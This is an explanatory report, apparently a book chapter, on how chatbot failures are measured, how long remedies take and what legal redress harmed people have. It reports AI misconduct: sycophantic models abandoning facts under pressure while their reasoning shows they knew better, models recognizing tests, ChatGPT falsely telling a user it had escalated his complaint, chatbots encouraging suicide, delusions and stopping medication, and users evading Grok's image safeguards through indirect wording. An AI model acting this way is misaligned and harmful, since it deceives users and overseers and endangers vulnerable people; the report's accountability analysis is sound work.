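It is uncertain whether Grok improved, but its safeguard clearly wasn't working. It complied in 29 of 43 tests, so its true compliance rate was very probably above half. Reuters also had no tests from before January 14, so its figures can't show how much the restrictions reduced the chatbot's compliance, if at all.

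Later evidence is less exact but points the same way. In *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, Desmarais (2026) reported a think tank's finding that an overwhelming majority of the Grok users' content it analyzed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. The finding describes what people made with Grok, presumably including many images that don't show real people, so it does not measure how often the safeguards failed.

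In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualized images and videos made with Grok, some showing celebrities and one showing the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. IBTimes UK covered the findings in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). According to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), users had learned to describe what they wanted without directly asking for an intimate scene. Some of the material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it, but this fixed only individual cases that a journalist had found, and anyone else affected still had to find their own.

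Canada's privacy commissioner reached a similar view in preliminary findings published before the share sale of SpaceX, which now owns Grok. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions were effective, which is different from finding that they had failed. This puts the burden on the company, which has the logs and could measure its failure rate. In November, two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies over the images. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) shows that the dispute had moved from whether the safeguards worked to how the companies had designed the product. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that the attorneys general argue the companies avoided safeguards from the start.

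### When a test finds no failures

Grok failed so often that a small test was enough to show it. A fix that leaves only rare failures is harder to check, because those failures may not appear in a small test.

If the chatbot gives a bad answer with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. A tester can ask how large $p$ could be before a clean result becomes implausible, taking 5 percent as the limit:

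$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If Ruth tries 300 conversations and every answer is good, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

Even a 1 percent failure rate affects many people when a chatbot is popular. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the 2025 rollback. If one in 500 of them mentioned wanting to stop a prescribed medicine, that would be a million people a week, and 10,000 of them would get bad advice at a 1 percent failure rate. Being reasonably sure that fewer than 100 people a week would get bad advice would take 30,000 conversations without a failure.

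The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI made a similar point about its own tests when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. The company added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this result together with evidence that the model sometimes recognizes a test.

A provider can get around some of these limits by sampling real conversations. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model produced forbidden content on traffic resembling what users send, with identifying details removed. It also reported that most of the apparent regressions in its standard safety tests were not statistically significant. That is useful to know, but the number of prompts matters just as much, because a test too small to show that Grok had improved would also be too small to show that it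 had got worse.

Some apparent failures come from the test. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.868 on hateful content. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. An outsider who saw only the score might have demanded an unnecessary fix that could have stopped the model from translating such text.

### Sycophancy since the 2025 rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made ChatGPT overly flattering. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported significant advances in minimizing sycophancy. Anthropic also reported markedly less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. But outside researchers have found that the problem remains, especially in long conversations.

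Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who persists in being wrong. The simulated user began with a question that contained a false claim or a stereotype, then challenged the chatbot's answer for up to 24 more messages, choosing a new argument each time based on the last reply. Another model judged whether the chatbot had given in, which meant stating the false claim as true without conditions. The table shows how often the chatbot had given in after 5 and after 25 messages, with 100 conversations for each model and type of question.

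| Model | False claims, 5 messages | False claims, 25 messages | Stereotypes, 5 messages | Stereotypes, 25 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include a few cases, between 2 and 8 percent, in which the chatbot's first answer already failed to correct the mistake. In the others, the chatbot first gave the right answer and then abandoned it.

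These percentages measure how much pressure the models can withstand, not how often people get sycophantic answers, since few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 messages. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which may have graded its own answers leniently, though it agreed with a human reader on 88 of 100 sampled replies. The models ran with a minimal system prompt, so a finished chatbot might hold out longer.

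Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning that some models wrote before answering. In 50 to 89 percent of the replies they analyzed where a model gave in, depending on the model, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In an argument about whether traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a statement that agreeing would be a lie and a plan to add a correction, but its reply left the correction out. More factual training would not fix this, because the model already had the fact.

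Emotional appeals weakened the models' positions more often than any other tactic, in 44.3 percent of the messages that used them. Ruth's conversations consisted largely of such appeals, though she was describing her life and not trying to win an argument.

Other tests give much lower numbers. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) put AI tutors under several kinds of pressure. Depending on the kind and round of pressure, GPT-5.2 made sycophantic errors in 0 to 26 percent of cases and Claude 4.5 in 2 to 17 percent. Each rate comes from only 42 tries, so the test can't reliably rank the two models.

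The results vary partly because small choices in a test change what it measures. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of an earlier sycophancy test, cites evidence that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of a statement substantially changes the result. It also notes that researchers usually rely on an automated judge without checking whether people would see the same behavior as sycophantic. A provider that chose its own test after a complaint could therefore accurately report either a large improvement or a small one.

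These figures don't measure how much better today's chatbots are than the GPT-4o of April 2025. That would require running the same test on both, which outsiders can't do because OpenAI has withdrawn the flattering version. The tests also mostly measure whether a model abandons a correct position, while the users of April 2025 complained about praise and encouragement. A chatbot could therefore score well on SPINE and still praise Ruth for being brave.

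Correcting sycophancy can itself cause a regression. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports a good result on sycophancy but also notes "wet blanket" responses, which err in the opposite direction from flattery. A user with a sound plan might now get a discouraging answer when the older model would have rightly told her to go ahead, and a test that counts only flattery would record that as an improvement.

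## How long remedies take

Remedy latency is the time from the first harm or complaint until a remedy takes effect. It depends heavily on which start and end dates someone chooses. A fix can pass every test and still come too late for the person harmed. For example, a repair two weeks after Ruth stopped her tablets would have protected other people but not her.

### Where the clock starts and stops

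Six dates can matter in a case like Ruth's:

1. First harm, when a bad answer first affects someone. Often nobody knows this date.
2. First complaint, when someone tells the provider or an authority.
3. Acceptance, when the provider or an authority agrees that the behavior should change.
4. Mitigation, when a change first suppresses the behavior for users.
5. Root-cause fix, when users get a system without the cause. Engineers may have found the cause months earlier.
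6. Confirmation, when someone, preferably outside the company, checks that the behavior has gone.

How quickly a company appears to have fixed a problem depends on which dates it quotes. OpenAI wrote that it "took immediate action" against ChatGPT's flattery. That is accurate counting from Sunday, April 27, 2025, when the company concluded that the model was misbehaving, because it edited the system prompt that night. But the update had begun reaching users on Thursday, April 24, and the rollback finished five days later, on Tuesday, April 29.

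X restricted Grok's sexualized images two days after Ofcom (2026) opened its investigation on January 12. *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the regulator's first contact with X to January 5, nine days before the restrictions. The images had begun to spread in late December, about three weeks before the restrictions.

X corrected Grok's false answer about ballot deadlines five days before the August 5 letter in which five state officials complained to Musk. According to the letter, published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024), Grok first gave the answer within hours of Biden's withdrawal on July 21, and it was corrected on July 31. The letter also led to a notice, which *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reported on August 26, three weeks after the letter and five weeks after the first false answer.

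How long a remedy takes also depends on the end date chosen. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, notes reports that on the morning after X announced its restrictions, people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. The remedy took about three weeks if measured to the announcement. If it counts as complete only once an outsider confirms that the safeguard works, it was still incomplete in June, when WIRED found more such images.

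The table puts six cases on the same clocks.

| Case | First known harm | Provider accepted the problem | First mitigation | Cause removed | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | April 24–25, 2025 | April 27 | April 27, system prompt | April 29 for the update, by rollback; no date for the older flattery | None |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | July 7, 2025, 11 p.m. Pacific time | July 9 | July 8, replies suspended | By July 12, if the old instructions were the whole cause | None |
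| Grok's sexualized images | Late December 2025 | January 3, 2026 | January 9, editing limited to subscribers | No date | Tests on January 27–28 found it still failing |
| Grok's ballot deadlines | July 21, 2024 | No public statement | July 31, answer corrected; Vote.gov notice by August 26 | Unknown | Reporters saw the notice by August 26 |
| Goblins | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025, as a minor quirk | Mid-March 2026, personality retired | By April 29, 2026, for later training | None; OpenAI's own counts fell, then rose with GPT-5.5 |
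| Refusals on America.gov | September 29, 2026 | Never | Earlier answers back by the afternoon of September 30 | Unknown | None |

The table includes America.gov for comparison, since nobody accepted that anything was wrong and the return of the earlier answers may have been chance. Because the site reuses stored answers, even a quick correction to the prompt might take up to two hours to reach users.

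### What separates hours from months

Much of the difference comes from where in the system the cause lies. xAI silenced Grok after 16 hours and could then delete the faulty instructions. OpenAI could not delete the goblins this way because a reward signal had already spread them into the training data. More than five months passed between OpenAI's first check and its published account of the repair.

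Publicity affects how soon a company starts work on a fix. Anyone on X could see Grok's antisemitic posts, while a mention of a goblin in a private chat looked harmless even to the researchers who counted such mentions. OpenAI had good reason not to hurry, so the case may overstate how long it would take to fix something dangerous.

The challenger's power also affects how long a remedy takes. The five officials who wrote to Musk represented 37 million people, and X took up to three weeks to add something similar to what they requested. The delay was probably not technical, because ChatGPT already sent election questions to the officials' preferred website under an arrangement between OpenAI and the national association behind the site. Ofcom gave X only four days to respond to its first concerns about the images, and Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* attributes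 the January restrictions to the regulator's activity and the public outcry. If someone edited America.gov on the president's behalf during the launch, no challenger in the table was more powerful or got a faster result.

Six cases are too few to show how much each factor contributes, especially since the factors tend to occur together. A complaint like Ruth's may have none of the advantages that made some of these remedies fast.

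### The harm done while waiting

The number of people affected during a delay is roughly

$$H = N \times r \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of users, $r$ is the share of them who receive a harmful answer in a given period, and $t$ is how long the behavior lasts. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Suppose that one in 10,000 of them received seriously harmful encouragement each week, a rate invented for this example. That is 50,000 people a week. The flattering update was fully in place for about four days, so

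$$H = 500{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{4}{7} \approx 28{,}600$$

Sixteen hours would have given about 4,800 people, and thirteen weeks 650,000.

An early mitigation reduces the number of people affected. OpenAI edited the system prompt about two and a half days into those four days. If the edit prevented 80 percent of the harmful answers, about 17,900 people were affected before it and 2,100 after it, or 20,000 in all. Noticing the problem and making each change a day sooner would have spared another 7,100. So when a full repair follows quickly, most of the harm occurs before the first change.

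When the repair is slow, a company can respond within hours and still do most of the harm afterward, at a rate too low to make the news. Suppose the company had relied on a line in the system prompt that prevented 90 percent of the harmful answers while it spent thirteen weeks training a new model. The remaining 10 percent would have affected 65,000 people, more than twice as many as would have been affected in four days with no mitigation.

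The formula treats everyone who gets a harmful answer as a new person, so it overstates the number of people harmed if the same people keep returning with the same problem. It can also understate the harm, because people share answers with others. Grok was available only to paying subscribers in July 2024, but by the officials' account its false ballot deadlines reached millions of people through posts that repeated them, and correcting the chatbot did not change those posts.

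### Fourteen years in Idaho

Older contested systems can take far longer to fix. K.W. v. Armstrong, the lawsuit over Idaho's secret Medicaid formula, began in January 2012, after the state cut the budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents them, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the state called its reasons for the cuts "trade secrets." The group won an injunction that stopped the cuts and made the state publish its formulas.

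The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) describes years of delay in replacing the budget tool. In March 2016 the court ruled that the tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment. In January 2017 it approved a settlement under which the state would build a new one and aim to finish by 2019. The state missed that goal, and then missed the June 2022 deadline the court set in response.

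By then Idaho had chosen a replacement and was close to using it. But the federal government had attached conditions to extra pandemic funding, and the state said they would force it to run the old and new assessments side by side. It decided to wait until the conditions expired in 2024, without asking the court for more time. Meanwhile, the plaintiffs asked to see the new tool's manual, but its publisher wanted to keep it secret, as the old formula had been. The court sided with the plaintiffs, the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start looking for a replacement again.

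In November 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps carry out its orders. In March 2025 it held the state in contempt, though it acknowledged "serious and significant efforts" and said one of the state's defenses was a close call. It ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring.

By September 2025 the state had narrowed its options to three assessment tools and expected to announce one by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. In January 2026 the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* described the state as back at "square one" and still identifying a new model. The delay also reduced the remedy's funding. In 2022 lawmakers had raised pay for the providers who help people live at home, partly to support the settlement's new services.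 Because the new tool never arrived, the 2026 legislature withdrew part of the raise, cutting $21.8 million for the coming year, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026).

The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* tells the people who sued that, until the new model is ready, their budgets will stay at the highest level they have received since July 2011. This mitigation has outlasted every deadline for fixing the root cause.

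### Are chatbots easier to revise than bureaucracies?

A chatbot can be corrected faster than Idaho's system. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an evening, without retraining staff, printing forms or waiting for federal approval. Even fixing the goblin problem took only months, while Idaho's remedy is still incomplete nine years after the settlement. A provider that controls the whole system also has fewer excuses for delay, because no outside publisher can withdraw the model it relies on.

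However, silencing Grok in 16 hours was a mitigation, while replacing Idaho's formula, which has taken years, is a root-cause fix. Idaho also had a mitigation, a guaranteed budget, and for the people it covers it works better than most changes to a chatbot. Each person can check the amount against a letter. The guarantee also avoids two weaknesses of a line in a system prompt, which may lose its effect in a long conversation and may be absent when someone uses another company's app.

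Bureaucracies can also act quickly when they have a substitute ready. In August 2020, the British government abandoned the algorithm that had marked down school-leavers in England. It did so only four days after the results came out, which was possible because teachers had already submitted their own grades. OpenAI's rollback took about as long because the company had an earlier model to go back to. A provider with no better version has to build one, and how long that takes depends on how quickly it finds the cause and on its training schedule.

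Companies probably still fix root causes in chatbots faster than agencies fix theirs, in months rather than years, though one harmless verbal habit is weak evidence for that comparison. Pi and colleagues list delay and strategic concession among the ways institutions limit their accountability, and chatbots may make such tactics easier. A company can announce a real change within a day and let the pressure fade before it addresses the cause, whereas an agency that delays has nothing new to show.

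### Deadlines in law

Some laws set time limits for corrections, but the clock and the thing to be corrected vary.

| Law | When the clock starts | What must happen | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | A person asks a company to correct or erase their data | The company tells them what it has done | One month, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests |
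| US Take It Down Act | A victim reports an intimate image posted without consent, including one made with AI | The platform removes it | 48 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider has reason to think that the system breaks the rules | The provider corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls it | "Immediately," with no number of days |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents with high-risk systems | The provider learns of the incident | The provider reports it to the authorities | Generally 15 days, and less for deaths or widespread harm |

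The data-protection deadline suits someone like Brian Hood, about whom a chatbot repeats a false claim. A month is enough to add a filter but hardly enough to retrain a large model, so the deadline pushes a company toward mitigation. The deadline would not help Ruth, because advice to stop taking tablets is not inaccurate data about her. Similarly, the 48-hour rule removes a picture that Grok has made but does not stop Grok from making another.

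The AI Act's duty to act immediately comes closest to what Ruth needs, but it covers only systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or to decide on public benefits, and a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't one. The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it. Authorities can also order corrections to AI systems that present a risk, to be made within 15 working days at most, but only after evaluating the system. The time limits in all these laws start from a request, a discovery or an official finding, so they don't include the time a fault harms people before anyone notices it.

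OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not appear to publish a time limit for answering complaints about a chatbot's behavior. They do set other time limits, such as Anthropic's notice period for retiring models. The closest thing to a schedule for corrections is OpenAI's aim of keeping its Model Spec no more than three months ahead of its models, but that goal applies to the whole document and sets no date for resolving a particular complaint.

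A provider could promise to reply to a serious complaint within a set number of days, but it could not honestly promise a date for a root-cause fix before it knew the cause. It could also promise to publish afterward when the behavior began, when it changed the system and when it removed the cause. OpenAI's accounts of the flattery and the goblins include many of those dates, but the company chose which cases to write about.

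## Redress for people already harmed

Even a provider that meets every deadline it set itself changes only future answers. Repairing the chatbot doesn't undo the conversation that persuaded Ruth to stop her tablets, and she may not even find out that the company now considers the behavior wrong. OpenAI explained on its website why it withdrew ChatGPT's flattering update, but people who had followed that version's advice had little reason to look there. Providers email customers about new features and prices, but rarely to warn them that an earlier answer may have been dangerous.

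### What happens to a complaint

The large providers let users click a thumbs-down or report button beside an answer, write to a support team, or fill in a privacy form. Under their privacy policies, OpenAI and Anthropic let people ask them to correct false personal information in an answer, though both warn that their models' complexity may make this impossible. For advice like Ruth's, which contains no false information about her, no provider appears to promise an investigation or a decision. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles, a company's complaint channel should offer more, including a known procedure with an approximate time for each stage.

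Allan Brooks tried to complain in May 2025. The *Amended Complaint* (2025), which the American legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed for him, describes him as a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario who had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and work. The chatbot then convinced him that he had discovered a groundbreaking mathematical theory. According to the group's case page, *Brooks v. OpenAI*, he spent more than 300 hours talking to it over 21 days, about 14 hours a day, and withdrew from his family and his business.

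When Brooks realized that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it that OpenAI needed to know. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later read more than a million words of the transcripts, recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that ChatGPT promised to escalate the conversation to OpenAI. When Brooks doubted this, it replied that his distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later it told him that human reviewers would treat the conversation as a "high-severity incident." ChatGPT had invented all of this, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that it can't request a human review or see whether an automatic flag exists.

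Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, offered his transcripts and warned that other people might be harmed. After an automated screening message, the first personal reply contained instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He asked the team to pass his report to its safety or legal staff. In the next reply, support told him that chatbots can make things up and suggested clicking thumbs-down on bad answers. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, and again nobody engaged with the details.

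Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, which receives an enormous number of messages and whose support staff mostly lack the training to help people in crisis. ChatGPT's false claim to have reported a complaint is harder to excuse. Someone who believes a complaint has gone through will probably stop trying, so the claim could have done more damage than admitting that ChatGPT couldn't report it. Another distressed user, who died in April 2025, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them truthfully, which is much cheaper than hiring a larger support team.

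An unanswered complaint to a company can still matter in court because it helps show what the company knew. OpenAI is fighting a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University by arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Other plaintiffs allege that they warned the company. Paul Hebert's suit accuses OpenAI of failing to respond to four suicide notifications in 2025 (Tech Observer, *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*, 2026). A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings that a ChatGPT user was a danger to others (eWeek, *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*, 2026).

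### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada is an example of successful redress. In November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. Air Canada's written policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

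In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied the test for negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

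Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights that would have cost 979.48 at the bereavement rate. The tribunal awarded the difference, 650.88 dollars. Interest and fees brought the total to 812.02.

The tribunal ordered only the payment, although it could have ordered Air Canada to do or stop doing something. It did not decide how accurate a chatbot has to be or how an airline should test one. A year before the ruling, in February 2023, an Air Canada employee had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" and had noted the problem for an update.

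Ruth would have a harder time under the same test. Moffatt had a screenshot of one false statement about a price, while much of what Ruth's chatbot told her was praise, which is neither true nor false. Her losses, a seizure and six months without driving, would also be harder to value in money than Moffatt's, which was the difference between two fares.

Consumer law can also cover what a company promises about its chatbot in general. On October 14, 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits cite dangerous medical advice among the harms. A state that wins such a case usually keeps the penalties, so people who were hurt get money only if the judgment or settlement provides for it.

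### False statements and reputation

Defamation law gives people redress for false statements that damage their reputation. In 2023, ChatGPT gave the journalist Frederick Riehl false output implicating the radio host Mark Walters in embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. Tedone (2026), a lawyer who reviewed the Georgia ruling, identifies three independent grounds for it.

The first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. He knew ChatGPT's limits, had seen several warnings and concluded that the story was false. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault, either through ordinary negligence or under the stricter standard of "actual malice." Public figures in the United States must meet that standard by proving that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Finally, he had no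 damages to recover. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that Walters admitted he had not been harmed. He couldn't get punitive damages because he had not first asked for a correction or retraction, as Georgia law requires.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained to Google before suing it. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard was spreading falsehoods about him, and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him that day and tried to help, but in February 2024 she told him that she had not succeeded and had resigned. He wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI made between August 14 and October 17, 2025, including invented accusations of rape and a fictitious criminal record.

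On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's request to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, Delaware courts accept a plaintiff's allegations as true and ask only whether he could possibly win. Adams distinguished the Walters ruling because the Georgia court had evidence of what Riehl had seen and believed. She would not assume that Google's disclaimers had reached the people who read about Starbuck. She also found it possible that his letters had told the responsible staff about the false statements and that the staff had left the statements uncorrected, which could support a finding of actual malice.

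Some of Starbuck's other evidence is weaker. He relies on answers from Google's own AI for his claims that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google deliberately engineered it to harm the political opponents of Google's executives. ChatGPT gave Brooks equally confident but false information about its internal workings. Adams held that Google would have to challenge the AI's answers with evidence, and she did not decide whether they were accurate.

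Starbuck had sued Meta in April 2025 over similar false statements and settled within months. As part of the settlement, he became an adviser to the company on preventing "bias" in its AI, according to Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. Few complainants could expect such a role, and his large following probably helped him get it.

The contrast with Walters suggests that anyone a chatbot defames should complain in writing and keep testing the chatbot afterward. The provider also has a reason to block the person's name altogether, as OpenAI did with Brian Hood, because each repetition after a complaint could count against it.

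Chatbots still fit poorly into defamation law, which usually deals with a publication that has known readers. Different users can get different answers to the same question, so a claimant may never learn how many people saw the false answer. Tedone expects the same difficulty in England, where a claimant has to show serious harm to reputation, and one reader who doesn't believe the story is unlikely to be enough.

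### Correction and erasure of personal data

A person who can't prove lost reputation may have a stronger claim under data-protection law. ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb took the case to Norway's regulator. Its *Complaint* (2025) relies on the accuracy principle in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation. Other articles let people have inaccurate data about them corrected, have data erased in some circumstances, and seek compensation.

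Under the accuracy principle, Holmen doesn't have to show that anyone believed the story. This makes disclaimers less useful to OpenAI than they were against Walters, since a notice can affect what a reader believes but doesn't make the data accurate. In an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a noyb lawyer argues that a company can't spread false information and then add a small notice that it may be untrue.

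noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output about Holmen and fine-tune the model, but nobody has a reliable method for removing one association from a large model. In an earlier noyb complaint, over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. ChatGPT no longer produces the story about Holmen. noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's ability to search the internet, so the underlying model may not have changed.

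Twenty months after Holmen complained, noyb still listed his case as pending, and Ireland's regulator was now handling it. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had already opened investigations of ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The Polish investigation followed a security researcher's complaint that ChatGPT had invented details about his life.

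Even if Holmen wins, the regulator can't award him damages. It can order a correction and fine OpenAI up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, but the fine goes to the state. To get money, Holmen would have to sue separately and prove actual damage, which can include distress. Some companies don't pay their fines. Pi and colleagues cite the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which ignored European penalties because it had no offices or assets in Europe. OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary, so it could not easily do the same.

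### Deaths and injuries

The most serious claims concern suicide, delusions and violence. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to kill himself before his death that April (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court that November, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him many times to seek help. The case does not appear to have reached trial.

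By the end of 2025 there were at least ten known suits against OpenAI and Character.AI, according to the psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026). They involved six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten had died by suicide. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve California suits against OpenAI, including Brooks's, and paused them until a trial judge took over. Under coordination, one judge handles the questions the cases share and the exchange of evidence, but each plaintiff still has to prove a separate claim. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on the same October day as the attorneys general and expect those four to join the coordinated cases.

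The plaintiffs rely mostly on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes this as applying traditional theories to a new technology. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful. A plaintiff can also argue that the manufacturer failed to warn of a risk. Either way, the defect must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm.

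Some of the people harmed had never used the chatbot. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued, saying she could not protect herself "from a danger she could not see" (Collins, O’Brien and Ortutay, 2025). The son's estate is suing separately in federal court, and OpenAI failed to stop that case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

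Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. Three more suits followed in September 2025, two of them in Colorado, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). That fall Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats, so other people's children got this protection about two months before the company settled with Garcia in January 2026. The parties did not disclose the terms. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the chatbot was defective or had caused her son's death.

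A suit filed in October 2026 is close to Ruth's case. The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who died earlier that year, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the drug that controlled her seizures. They argue that it in effect practiced medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. No court has yet tested whether this contributed to her death. The encouragement Ruth received over several evenings is harder to connect to what she did next than a dosing schedule, which is a specific instruction that a judge can read.

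### Proving that the chatbot made the difference

In most civil cases the claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that 100 people with epilepsy describe their tiredness to an overly agreeable chatbot and 40 of them stop their tablets. Suppose also that 25 of the 100 would have stopped anyway, and that the chatbot never persuades anyone to continue. For any one of the 40, the probability that the chatbot made the difference is

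$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.40 - 0.25}{0.40} = 0.375$$

where $p_1$ is the share who stop after talking to the chatbot and $p_0$ is the share who would have stopped without it. On these figures alone, all 40 would lose in court, although the chatbot made 15 of them stop. Ruth could improve her chances with evidence about herself, such as a message from the first evening in which she planned to stay on the tablets until her next appointment.

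A provider's admission that a behavior was wrong helps only the people it covers. OpenAI's admission about flattery concerned only its update of late April 2025. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that before he attempted suicide, GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus. Brinsa, in *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow*, points out that Lines's worst exchanges were in March, so the April update can't have caused them. Brooks's worst exchanges were in May, after OpenAI had rolled the update back. In August 2025, OpenAI made a broader admission that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That describes both men's experience much better, but it doesn't prove what happened to either of them.

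Transcripts are the best evidence, and the company holds most of the information that would explain them. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but he could run that test only because Brooks still had the messages. When the user has died, the family may not have them. The suit over Suzanne Adams's death alleges that OpenAI refused to release her son's full chat history. Courts can order disclosure. In January 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized conversations in a group of copyright cases, according to Edelson (2026), a law firm that represents plaintiffs. But a claimant usually has to file a suit and survive a motion to dismiss first.

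Many losses are also too small for anyone to pursue. Moffatt paid 125 dollars in fees to recover about 650, and nobody would pay that to recover 40. If a chatbot gives 100,000 people the wrong refund deadline and each loses 40 dollars, they lose 4 million dollars in total, yet there may be no claims.

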